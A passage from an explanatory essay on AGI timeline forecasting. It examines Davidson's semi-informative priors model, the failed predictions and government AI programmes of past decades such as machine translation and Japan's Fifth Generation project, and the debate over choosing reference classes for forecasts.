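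| Even chance by 10⁴¹ operations, an estimate for all nervous systems during evolution | 13% | 22% |
| Equal chance for every tenfold increase between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ operations | 15% | 28% |

In the fourth method, Davidson spreads an 80 percent chance of AGI evenly across the twenty tenfold increases between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹, which gives 4 percent for each. By his count, training runs had already covered 2.7 of the twenty without producing AGI, which raises the chance for each remaining one to about 4.5 percent. If training runs cover 3.3 more by 2036, the chance of AGI by then is 15 percent. If they cover 6.3 more, it is 28 percent.

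He gave equal weight to the four methods and to both spending assumptions, and arrived at 15 percent. He admits that the comparisons with brains and evolution depart from the spirit of the exercise, since they involve claims about what AGI would need, but he kept them because they led to similar conclusions.

### The combined forecast

Davidson gave each of the three versions 30 percent of the initial weight and reserved 10 percent for the possibility that AGI cannot be built. He then reduced the weight of any version that implied AGI was likely by 2020. For example, a version that implied a 50 percent chance of no AGI by 2020 would end up with twice the weight of one that implied a 25 percent chance.

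This step gives another argument against high first-trial probabilities. Suppose someone starts out 20 percent sure that AGI is impossible and, if it is possible, gives it a 1/10 chance of being developed in the first year. After 64 years without success, she should be 67 percent sure that it is impossible, which Davidson finds implausible. If she had instead started with a first-year chance of 1/300, she would be only 23 percent sure.

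| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, by 2036 | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years, by 2036 | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computation, by 2036 | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Combined, by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Combined, by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The low combined estimate starts from 1/1000 and leaves out computation. The high estimate starts from 1/100 and mostly counts from 2000 or later, which removes many of the failures.

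The forecast chance reaches 8 percent in the first 16 years but rises only 12 points in the next 64. By Epoch AI's reading of the curve, it passes 10 percent around 2044 and stays below 50 percent for the rest of the century. The rise slows partly because past failures accumulate and partly because Davidson assumed that, after 2036, spending on the largest training run would stay constant and growth in the number of researchers would slow to about 4 percent a year. If resources kept growing as fast as before, the chance by 2100 would be higher.

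### Whether a first trial means anything

Critics object that AI research is nothing like a series of equal chances, and that a "first trial" with its own probability has no clear meaning. In 1957 nobody had the computers or the ideas that AGI would need, so the real chance that year was practically zero. Inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on the electric light bulb for centuries and got nowhere, whereas by the late nineteenth century dozens of designs worked. On this view, the chance of success stays near zero until the prerequisites exist and then climbs steeply, so early failures are almost no evidence about later chances. Some inventing does resemble repeated draws from a lottery, such as Thomas Edison's search through thousands of plant materials for a good filament, but by then other people had solved much of the problem.

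Davidson accepts that the trials are a fiction. In Appendix 12 of the report he argues that the forecast does not need them, because the calculation amounts to a curve that gives a probability to each possible amount of total effort. With one virtual success, the chance that AGI arrives in exactly the nth year is

(N − 1)/((N + n − 2)(N + n − 1))

A reader can accept or reject this curve without believing that AI research consists of trials. The first-trial probability of 1/300 then has very little to do with the chance of success in 1957. It serves to choose a curve that gives AGI a 25 percent chance in the first century of research, with a long tail in case it takes far longer.

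Davidson then argues that other reasonable curves would change the forecast by less than a factor of two. If the yearly chance were known to be a constant 1/300, AGI would have a 5.2 percent chance by 2036 instead of 4.2 percent. He also tried a model in which AGI needs several independent achievements, which makes success in the first few years almost impossible. Keeping the chance for the first century at about 25 percent, he got 5.4 percent with two achievements and 6.9 percent with a hundred. The estimate rises because the model moves probability from the 1950s and 1960s to later decades. He says the argument is not watertight.

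The model with several achievements answers the complaint about the early years. It is less successful against someone who claims to know what is still missing, because it assumes only that at least one achievement remains. Suppose that three independent achievements have still not been made after 64 years. Even under Laplace's generous rule, each has only a 20 percent chance of coming by 2036, so the chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. Sceptics who point to particular abilities that machines lack are arguing this way. The weakness of their argument is that it assumes independence, when one advance might supply several of the missing abilities at once.

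The academics who reviewed the report before publication raised other difficulties. Davidson's longest answer to the objection about trials is in his reply to Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, began by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions. The published report opens with a table of its main inputs.

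Another reviewer was uncomfortable with using a single probability. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both give heads a 50 percent chance, although their knowledge differs greatly. The model partly addresses this, because the number of virtual successes shows how readily an estimate should change and the weights show how far the versions disagree. But people who repeat the 8 percent figure usually omit this information, and the range of 1 to 18 percent better shows how little the method can establish.

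Reviewers also proposed other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the time between the first idea of a technology and its realisation, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson did not work out what first-trial probabilities these would give, but failures and very long delays would presumably lower his estimate. He wanted to test the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century. Without such a test, nobody knows whether events that the method rates at 8 percent happen about 8 percent of the time.

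### The same calculation at the end of 2026

An observer at the end of 2026 who holds that AGI does not yet exist has seen 70 failures and has ten years left before the end of 2036. With the same first-trial probability, the calendar-year version gives

10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10/379, or about 2.6 percent

The denominator is the same as in 2020 because each year without AGI adds one to the count of failures and takes one from the count of years still to come. The chance of AGI by 2036 therefore drops by 1/379 with each such year. If the observer looks 16 years ahead instead, to 2042, the chance is 16/385, which rounds to 4.2 percent, as in 2020.

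The result would be the same if AI had made no progress since 2020. By the end of 2026, a general model had solved nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems that their creators had thought might challenge AI for decades, but the calculation still counts 2026 as one more failure. Davidson deliberately excluded all evidence about what AI systems can do so that readers could settle on a starting point first and consider that evidence separately.

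In 2021 he thought the evidence he had left out should lower the forecast for the next few years, because AI was still far behind people at running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research. He suggested that anyone who could rule out AGI before 2026 should count those years as failures too, which cut his combined estimate for 2036 from 8.0 to 4.6 percent. He expected some evidence to raise the forecast over longer periods, and noted that expert surveys gave higher probabilities than his. How far to adjust the 2.6 or 4.6 percent now depends on how large the gap between current systems and AGI is and how fast it is closing, and the prior contains no information about either.

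Training computation has also grown faster than Davidson's conservative assumption. Berg and Ho's figures imply that the largest training run known in July 2025 used about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, or roughly 1,300 times as many as GPT-3. Davidson had conservatively assumed an increase of about 2,000 times by 2036, so most of the growth he assumed over sixteen years took place in five. Berg and Ho expected ordinary growth to lead to a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations around the end of 2029. That would be about 670,000 times GPT-3's total, much closer to the 2 million times Davidson assumed under aggressive spending.

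Fast growth in computation can lower the forecast if it does not produce AGI. In the version that gives every tenfold increase an equal chance of producing AGI, training runs had covered about 5.8 of the twenty increases by July 2025, which leaves a chance of about 5.2 percent for each of the rest. If computation still reaches the aggressive level by 2036, another 3.2 increases remain, and the chance of AGI by then is about 17 percent. That is down from 28 percent in 2020 because half of the expected growth has already happened without producing AGI.

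But companies increased their training runs a thousandfold because the earlier models had been useful and they expected the next ones to be better. Davidson recognised this problem in the case of researchers. He wrote that the field's rapid growth was itself evidence of impressive progress and that none of his definitions of a trial took this into account. In his model, a training run lowers the estimate by the same amount whether it produces a much more capable system or nothing of use.

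## Failed forecasts and failed programmes as counter-precedents

Davidson's calculation counts each year without AGI as one failure, regardless of what researchers had promised for that year. Sceptics think the promises matter, because they see earlier AI research as the closest precedent for AI research today. They argue that it had the same goal and that its leaders repeatedly predicted success by dates that passed without it. Governments that shared these hopes spent hundreds of millions of dollars on programmes that fell short. If the best-informed people of 1960 were wrong by decades, people can fairly question whether to trust their successors.

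### What the founders of AI predicted

The best-known forecasts come from a talk that Herbert Simon wrote with Allen Newell and gave in 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be chess champion, that one would discover and prove an important new theorem, that one would write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. None of the four forecasts had clearly come true by 1967.

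Simon based these dates on a handful of programs. One could tell the letter O from the letter A, another found proofs in logic, a third played a fair game of draughts, and a fourth designed small electric motors. He admitted that such programs were "still very few", but he thought they showed how people solve problems for which they have no fixed procedure. If so, the remaining work was to apply the same principles to harder problems.

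Some of Simon's contemporaries objected at once. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote the mathematician Richard Bellman, who in 1958 called it "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without defining those words. Simon never withdrew the predictions. In an email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov the year before, thirty years after Simon's deadline, so his verdict makes sense only if a forecast isn't penalised for getting the date wrong.

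The mathematician I. J. Good made bolder forecasts, which Muehlhauser traced to their original sources. In 1962 Good guessed that by 1978, for about $500 million, people would have a machine able to learn as a child does and then design a better one. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years, so his central date was now sixteen years later than the one he had given eight years before.

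Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He also thought this might take little computing power. In 1961 he said that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could possibly match people in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, though he doubted this. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6, a 2015 smartphone, is 2.9 million times as fast as the 704.

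### Where the usual story exaggerates

Muehlhauser asked whether AI's history of hype was a reason to discount current forecasts. He concluded that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people who retell it often exaggerate it.

One of Muehlhauser's examples is Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years. People usually leave out what Simon said about the jobs in which workers would keep a comparative advantage. Because of those remarks, Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. But comparative advantage depends on how much better machines are at one job than at another, so people can have it in some jobs even when machines can do all of them. Simon's remarks show that he did not expect mass idleness in 1980, though they hardly weaken his forecast of what machines would be able to do.

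Another famous quotation may be false. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Other researchers who had talked to the reporter, Brad Darrach, complained that he had invented quotations. His article also contains errors. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot as fit to explore the Moon for months, though it could barely get along a straight corridor. Minsky's 1967 book is a safer source for showing that he was overconfident.

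The opinions of ordinary researchers were also more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll from the previous year of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. It asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

| Answer in 1972 | Share of respondents | Latest date implied |
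|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | None |

These percentages are Muehlhauser's. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* likewise describes the answers as roughly evenly divided, but it also says that almost everyone expected more than twenty years, which does not fit the 27 percent. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median answer was fifty years, longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys. She infers that AI researchers did not simply say "twenty years" every year after 1956. Public forecasts also tend to come from optimists, and the collection she used contained only eleven other forecasts from before 1980.

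The 1972 poll contradicts the charge that everyone in the field expected AI within a few years. When Grace wrote, almost three quarters of its answers could still have turned out right. The fifty-year forecasts have since failed, so 59 percent of the respondents were too optimistic, and the rest may yet prove to be.

In the AI boom of the 1980s, companies were mostly buying expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to one narrow task. The computer maker DEC used one to configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Yet the collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel,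 where senior scientists warned that expectations were too high. The later collapse in sales is good evidence about expert systems, but few people had promised that those systems would lead to general intelligence.

### Machine translation

The failed forecast for machine translation is harder to excuse, because the field had a public demonstration, a predicted date and a decade of government money. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating Russian sentences into English. The program had 250 words and six grammar rules (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). Leon Dostert, the Georgetown scholar behind the approach, conceded that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one, but in an IBM press release (1954) he expected electronic translation to arrive "five, perhaps three years hence".

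In 1964 the American agencies funding the research asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy's committee, ALPAC, concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), describes how the Georgetown group tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, but needed people to correct the output. This took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more. In a separate test, people reading uncorrected machine translations of physics texts were 21 percent slower than those reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.

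The sentences from the 1954 demonstration read better than anything the programs of 1964 produced. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers that comparison a flaw in the committee's method, since IBM and Georgetown had built the early program to handle a small set of chosen sentences, while the later ones had to accept any text. The same difference made the demonstration a poor guide to when general machine translation would arrive, because with only 250 words the programmers could deal with every ambiguity in advance.

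Michie called language interpretation the "graveyard" of many well-financed translation projects. He gives an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence. Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared violence" is changed to "advocated revolution", it means the women. A program translating the sentence into French has to choose between *ils* and *elles*, and grammar alone does not determine which is right. The program also needs information about councilmen, demonstrations and revolutions.

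ALPAC put government spending on machine translation at about $20 million. Hutchins thinks $12 million to $13 million is more accurate, because the larger figure includes computer equipment and unrelated linguistics. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) suggested that the report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, although work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

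The quality of the output was one reason for this. Another was the committee's finding that the government did not need machine translation. About 500 translators were looking for work through the employment service in Washington, which had no open requests for full-time translators. ALPAC did not think fully automatic translation was impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led translation research at MIT and was convinced that it would one day be feasible, although it was "anybody's guess" when researchers would have the necessary knowledge.

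### Three larger programmes

Governments tried again in the 1980s with far more money. In 1981, Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. ICOT, the institute that ran the project, stated in *Aim of the Project* that the central function of future computers would be logical inference from stored knowledge. The engineers therefore used logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They planned to speed this up by running many processors at once. In *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, Ishikawa (1993) puts the project's cost at ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million, and its staff at about 100 young engineers.

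Japan's Fifth Generation project did build its machines. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's computing society, lists five models, one with 512 processors, and calls the system the fastest and largest of its type in the world. But by 1992 the computer industry had gone in a different direction, and the machines ended up in a museum. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, judged the project much more favourably, and thought its most valuable part was the way the planners had gathered experts and agreed on a plan. That may be a useful lesson in how to organise research, but the project was meant to build intelligent computers.

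The US Defense Department set up the Strategic Computing Initiative partly in response to Japan. Its military aims included vehicles that could navigate on their own. Levin and Maas think the programme was really pursuing AGI and began too early. Driverless vehicles crossed the desert in a DARPA race in 2005, twelve years after the programme ended.

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that researchers could build a detailed simulation of a human brain within ten years. He later led the European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013. The following year hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its aims and management. Its managers then focused more on shared brain atlases, data and computing tools, and the project ended in 2023 without a simulation of a whole human brain. The project failed to copy the brain, which most AI developers were not trying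 to do.

| Programme | Goal | Dates | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US machine translation | Usable English from Russian scientific text | 1954–1965 | $12–20 million | People still had to correct the output |
| Fifth Generation | Computers that reason from stored knowledge | 1982–1992 | $417 million | Working machines that industry did not adopt |
| Strategic Computing | AGI, as Levin and Maas read it | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | No AGI |
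| Human Brain Project | A simulated human brain | 2013–2023 | About €600 million | Atlases and tools, but no simulated brain |

Supporters of a large AI programme can reply that nobody has yet tried one on the scale of Apollo. Strategic Computing's $100 million a year was worth roughly $200 million to $250 million in 2020 money, well under 1 percent of the $80 billion a year that Levin and Maas derive from the Manhattan Project. But a small budget can't fully explain Strategic Computing's failure, because the Human Genome Project succeeded on about $400 million a year. More importantly, the geneticists started with a working method, while DARPA had none for producing general intelligence.

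Levin and Maas also argue that failures of this kind should not end the discussion, because even if governments attempted ten such programmes and nine started too early, the tenth would make the possibility worth taking seriously. This is a reasonable argument for paying attention, but it gives little reason to expect any particular programme to work, since each would have a one in ten chance.

### Fusion power

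Outside AI, sceptics most often mention fusion power, which people joke has been thirty years away for decades. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that within two decades someone would find a way to release fusion energy under control. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California used lasers to deliver 2.05 megajoules to a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules out, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

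ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, is meant to show that a much larger machine can release more energy than its fuel absorbs as heat. It will not generate electricity, and no fusion plant supplies a grid today. Levin and Maas (2020) cite a projected cost of just under $2 billion a year over twelve years of construction. In 2024 ITER's managers announced a new schedule, with research starting in 2034 and full operation with fusion fuel in 2039.

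Fusion is a serious counterexample to arguments from existence proofs and large budgets, because it has had both. Physicists know that fusion powers the Sun, understand the reactions, and can measure how far an experiment falls short by comparing the energy put in with the energy released. They still missed Bhabha's date by almost fifty years, and by more if the test is a working power station. AI researchers have no comparable way to measure how far they are from AGI, so there is even less reason to trust their dates.

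The analogy between fusion and AI is less helpful for explaining what causes the delay. A fusion reactor has to hold fuel at more than 100 million degrees inside a structure that survives the radiation, and each new design can take decades to build and test. Software developers can try a new idea in days or months. Fusion shows how slow progress towards a well-understood goal can be when experiments are huge and expensive, but those conditions only partly apply to AI.

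### Goals that people reached late

Several of the missed goals were met in the end. The table compares them with goals that are still open, counting delays to 2026.

| Goal | Forecast | Deadline | Met | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years |
| Important new theorem | Simon and Newell, 1957 | 1967 | 1996 or 2026 | 29 or 59 years |
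| Useful translation without human correction | Dostert, 1954 | 1959 | 2010s, for everyday text | More than 50 years |
| Controlled fusion | Bhabha, 1955 | 1975 | 2022, in a laboratory | 47 years |
| Machines capable of any human work | Simon, 1960 | 1980 | No | 46 years so far |
| Machine that learns like a child and improves its own design | Good, 1962 | 1978 | No | 48 years so far |
| Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | Minsky, 1967 | About 1997 | No | 29 years so far |
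| Simulated human brain | Markram, 2009 | 2019 | No | 7 years so far |

Some of these dates depend on judgement. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra, but a stricter reader might choose the 2026 disproof of the unit distance conjecture instead. In both cases people had posed the question, so neither program quite "discovered" its theorem. Minsky's deadline is based on a generation of thirty years. Simon's predictions about music and psychology are omitted because neither has an agreed test.

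The table is an unreliable basis for correcting other forecasts, for example by multiplying every confident date by four because chess took forty years instead of ten. Nobody knows how long the open goals will take, and an average over the completed ones leaves out the longest delays. These forecasts are also famous largely because they failed. People quote Simon on chess far more often than they quote Piet Hut, who thought Go might take a hundred years when it took nineteen.

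### Dates, methods and the goal itself

The failed forecasts give most reason to doubt predicted dates that researchers base on an impressive demonstration. Simon based his on a few programs that solved small problems, and Dostert based his on a translation system with a vocabulary of 250 words. Dreyfus's warning that early success on simple problems may not carry over to harder ones applies to both, and to any later forecast made on the same basis, however eminent the forecaster.

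Some people doubted the optimistic forecasts at the time. In a 1961 discussion, John McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC, that computers would soon do much more. He answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce had opened his lecture by saying that he was no expert on computers. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Pierce and Claude Shannon after more than 40. He admits that he can't be sure, since he already knows what happened.

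The failures differ as evidence about methods. By about 1950 Alan Turing and Shannon had each described the kind of search that Deep Blue later used. Simon's forecast failed mainly for lack of computing power, which arrived after decades of faster chips. Translation needed a new method. Engineers eventually made it work by training neural networks on huge collections of translated text, and mostly gave up writing rules by hand. Michie had been sure that only a system with a store of knowledge could solve translation. He was right that it depends on knowledge of the world, but he did not foresee that a network could learn enough of that knowledge from text.

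The failures of hand-written rules and logic programming are therefore poor evidence against the neural networks that replaced them. Sceptics can still point out that leading researchers in each period trusted the method of the day, and that neural networks may also have a limit their users have not noticed. That possibility should make people less certain that current techniques are enough, but showing that such a limit exists requires evidence about neural networks themselves.

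The record is much weaker evidence against the goal itself. The ALPAC report, the most damaging in the field's early history, published an expert's confident opinion that machine translation would succeed, and he was right. Specific AI goals were bound to be reached before general ones, because a machine that could do any human work could also play chess and translate Russian. A sceptic may object that only specific goals have been reached so far, but the same list of successes and failures would exist today whether general machine intelligence is ten years away, a century away or impossible.

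## How the choice of precedents changes the answer

People who expect machine intelligence soon and people who doubt it mostly agree about what happened. Both accept that Apollo met its deadline and that the Fifth Generation project missed its goal. They disagree about which of these cases to count as precedents, and that choice can change a forecast severalfold.

### What a list of successes leaves out

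In *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, Davidson says that he would ideally base his estimate on data about how often ambitious scientific fields reach their goals, but he used a list of successes instead.

An invented example shows how much the missing failures could matter. Suppose researchers pursued 20 ambitious goals for 100 years each and reached 10, 5 or 2 of them. In Davidson's model, with one virtual success, the chance of reaching a goal within 100 years is 100/(N + 99), where 1/N is the first-trial probability. Setting this equal to the share of goals reached gives N. The model then gives the chance of success in the next 16 years for a field that has already failed for 64 years, as AI had by 2020.

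| Goals reached, out of 20 | First-trial probability | Chance in the next 16 years, after 64 failures | Average time to reach those goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/101 | 8.9% | 39 years |
| 5 | 1/301 | 4.2% | 46 years |
| 2 | 1/901 | 1.6% | 49 years |

The chance of success is more than five times as high in the top row as in the bottom row, but the average times in the last column are nearly the same. Any goal that researchers reach within a century must take less than a century, however rarely they succeed. Someone with records of only the successes would see averages between 39 and 49 years, and with so few cases could not tell which row was true. Completion times from a list of successes are therefore very weak evidence of how often people succeed.

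Davidson corrects for this bias by lowering his estimate from 1/100 to 1/300, which is roughly the step from the first row to the second. In effect, he assumes that researchers reach a quarter of such goals in a century instead of half. If someone counted and found that they reach only a tenth, he would have to cut the estimate by another factor of three.

His list also mixes discoveries and inventions with the spread of technologies through an economy, but this fault matters less. If a forecaster assumes that AGI has an even chance of arriving within a group's average time, the group with the shorter average gives an 11.3 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and the group with the longer average gives 8.5 percent.

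The wording of a goal can also determine whether it counts as a success. Davidson's list includes the atomic bomb but not fusion power. Listing "using nuclear energy" as a single goal gives a quick success, while listing fission and fusion separately gives one success and one failure.

### The projects that Levin and Maas left out

Levin and Maas's selection is easier to check because the projects missing from it appear elsewhere in their paper. They include the ITER fusion reactor in a cost comparison of large projects and discuss Strategic Computing in a footnote, but neither is among the five "most comparable precedents" that, they write, large-scale engineering brought to fruition.

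They have a partial defence. ITER was still under construction in 2020, so its outcome was unknown. They also use the five projects to ask not whether AGI will succeed but a narrower question, whether its last stage will need large-scale engineering or only a single cheap discovery. An unfinished project gives little evidence about that. The omission of Strategic Computing is harder to defend because, on their own reading, it was the only one of these programmes that aimed at AGI. It seems at least as comparable as the gravitational-wave observatory they included.

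Readers can easily mistake the list for a success rate of five out of five. Another footnote in the paper mentions the International Space Station, which was completed. Adding the station, ITER and Strategic Computing to the list makes eight projects, six of which had reached their goals by 2020. Adding four disappointments from earlier in this history (American machine translation, the Fifth Generation project, the Human Brain Project and the Superconducting Super Collider) makes it six out of twelve. But that isn't the true rate either, because sceptics chose those four for having fallen short. Nobody in this debate has listed all the large technical programmes that governments started in a given period and checked how each one ended.

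### Reference class tennis

*The Outside View isn't magic*, a 2017 essay on forecasting, uses the term "reference class tennis" for disputes in which each side insists on its own reference class for a case and rejects the other's. For example, an enthusiast groups AGI with the atomic bomb, while a sceptic groups it with fusion power. Collecting more cases does not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which cases are relevant.

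Such disputes are hard to avoid because nobody can choose a class without some idea of what causes the outcome. *Multitudinous outside views*, a 2020 essay by an experienced tournament forecaster, uses the example of how long Kim Jong Un will live. Life expectancy for North Korean men is 68, but Kim's father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82. A political scientist would look at dictators instead, preferably those of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's ruler was killed after he gave up his nuclear programme. This last class fits Kim best but has no other members.

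AI raises the same difficulty. The essay suggests that the economist Robin Hanson, who reviewed Davidson's report, would probably compare AI with other supposedly revolutionary technologies that had not yet attracted much investment, and that Yudkowsky would probably choose the evolution of intelligence, sped up to match the recent pace of progress in computing. Many technologies in Hanson's class disappointed their supporters, while Yudkowsky's class contains only one process, which did produce human intelligence. Each choice follows from a view about what AI is, so people who do not share that view have no reason to accept the class.

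*The Outside View isn't magic* recommends looking for an explanation that makes it unnecessary to choose between precedents. Its example is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. If a government rewards schools for higher test scores, schools find ways to raise scores without teaching children more. Someone who knows only that such schemes often fail has to argue about whether a new scheme resembles the old ones, while someone who understands the cause can ask whether the people who gain from a higher figure can manipulate it. A shoe factory has almost no influence on national income, for example, so a central bank can safely use national income as a target.

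For AI, such an explanation would specify what general intelligence requires and how quickly researchers are acquiring it. Kokotajlo attempted one for flight in his work on aircraft engines, but there is no agreed equivalent for AGI, which is largely why people argue from precedents.

### Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo and the "outside view"

Forecasters often call reference class forecasting "taking the outside view", in contrast to the inside view, which reasons from the details of the case. Kokotajlo wants people to stop using both terms. He found that they applied "outside view" to many other habits, such as extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, or distrusting a claim because it sounds strange. His impression was that only about one use in five involved a reference class.

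Kokotajlo objects that people credit these habits with a reputation that psychologists established only for reference class forecasting. Someone who adds ten years to a forecast because they think people are generally too optimistic about AI has guessed the size of the correction. The guess may be sensible, but the evidence for reference class forecasting does not support it. He still values most of the methods and asks only that people name the one they are using.

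Yudkowsky doubted that a change of vocabulary would help, because he expected people to call whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting" and go on choosing classes that gave the answer they wanted. He proposed instead that a comparison should count as only an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. In his view, the experiments that support reference class forecasting tested people on another case of exactly the same kind, such as how late they would finish their Christmas shopping, judged by previous years. He contrasted this with picking five historical events that all had the same outcome and claiming that a sixth belongs with them, a description that closely fits Levin and Maas's five precedents.

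A new railway easily passes Yudkowsky's test because it resembles older railways about as much as they resemble one another. AGI fails if the class contains only expert systems or only particle accelerators, but it might pass if the class is as varied as Davidson's list, which ranges from antibiotics to the jumbo jet. The test is therefore easiest to pass with a very mixed class, whose average is also the least informative about any particular member. This makes the test a good way to reject bad comparisons, but a comparison that passes may still be uninformative.

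Other people in the exchange defended the wider use of outside views. One replied that treating next year as comparable to the last ten is also a judgement, though a much easier one than any about AI. He said people can use any method to support a conclusion they have already reached, and he did not think reference classes were worse than other methods in this respect. Another pointed to the forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, where participants could also choose among many classes for each question. This did not seem to stop the good forecasters from doing well. He thought most people are so bad at reasoning from a detailed theory of a complicated subject that even a rough comparison may improve their forecasts.

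His example was some people's argument that AI had reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers matched an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive soon after computers match a human brain. But Hans Moravec had already written in *Mind Children* that machines had recently reached insect level, and in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom dated the same achievement to the 1970s. If capable people have had this impression of such different machines, decades apart, it is a poor measure of progress.

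This class works better than a list of inventions because it contains one kind of judgement, made by similar people about the same question. *The Outside View isn't magic* also accepts comparisons across different periods when they concern human bias. People in 1960 and 2026 may make the same mistakes about machines even if the machines have little in common.

### Whether the dispute is about history

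*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over AI's future depend more on beliefs about how technology changes over time than on facts about the technology. It divides participants into "transformationalists", who think that AGI is coming and will transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI will meet such expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones call it likely. Strong skeptics think long-range forecasts are not worth making, while weak ones make them but expect slower growth.

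According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate has to take a position on three questions, and science cannot settle any of them:

- Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could people recognise it if it did?
- How long a stretch of history should a forecast draw on, and how far ahead can it look?
- Will innovation speed up, continue steadily or stagnate?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed, drawing opposite conclusions from much the same history. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used data from Modis's early research and argued that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially, because a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. Modis thinks that anything subject to competition eventually meets a limit, so the steep part of the curve is only the middle of an S-curve, which looks almost the same as an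 exponential until growth slows.

Both kinds of curve have misled people. Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams, who had started from the growth of coal output, forecast in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent, though he warned that the figure was only notional. Use in the United States has since reached about 92 percent.

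Longer histories do not solve the problem. Kurzweil extends his curve back to the Big Bang, and Hanson has proposed a series that runs from the evolution of the human brain through farming and industry to computer copies of human minds. *The Outside View isn't magic* objects that the early parts of such series contain very few points, which their makers may have picked because they fit the pattern. It also argues that each event already has its own explanation, so there is no reason to expect a common cause. A commenter disagreed and suggested that changes in how innovations spread might explain several transitions.

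Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof. To say that AGI is on the horizon, they must argue that machines can be intelligent, that the course of history remains much the same over long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. The prediction requires less than this, because researchers could build AGI while progress in medicine, transport and energy slowed, as long as progress in AI continued. Fisher and Severini also cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. That is a good reason to doubt Kurzweil's law, but AI developers could still reach AGI by hiring more researchers and using more computers.

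Skeptics who give a date, such as those confident that AGI is at least a century away, also have to assume something about how fast technology will advance. Only the strong skeptics avoid this, by making no long-range forecast.

Fisher and Severini are most persuasive about forecasts for the distant future, where current systems provide little guidance. Their claim is weaker for the next few years, because researchers can test questions about the technology, such as whether models can work reliably for a week without supervision or do well at tasks that no program can check. The results would not settle when AGI will arrive, but they should change forecasts in both camps.

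### Forecasts that someone went back and checked

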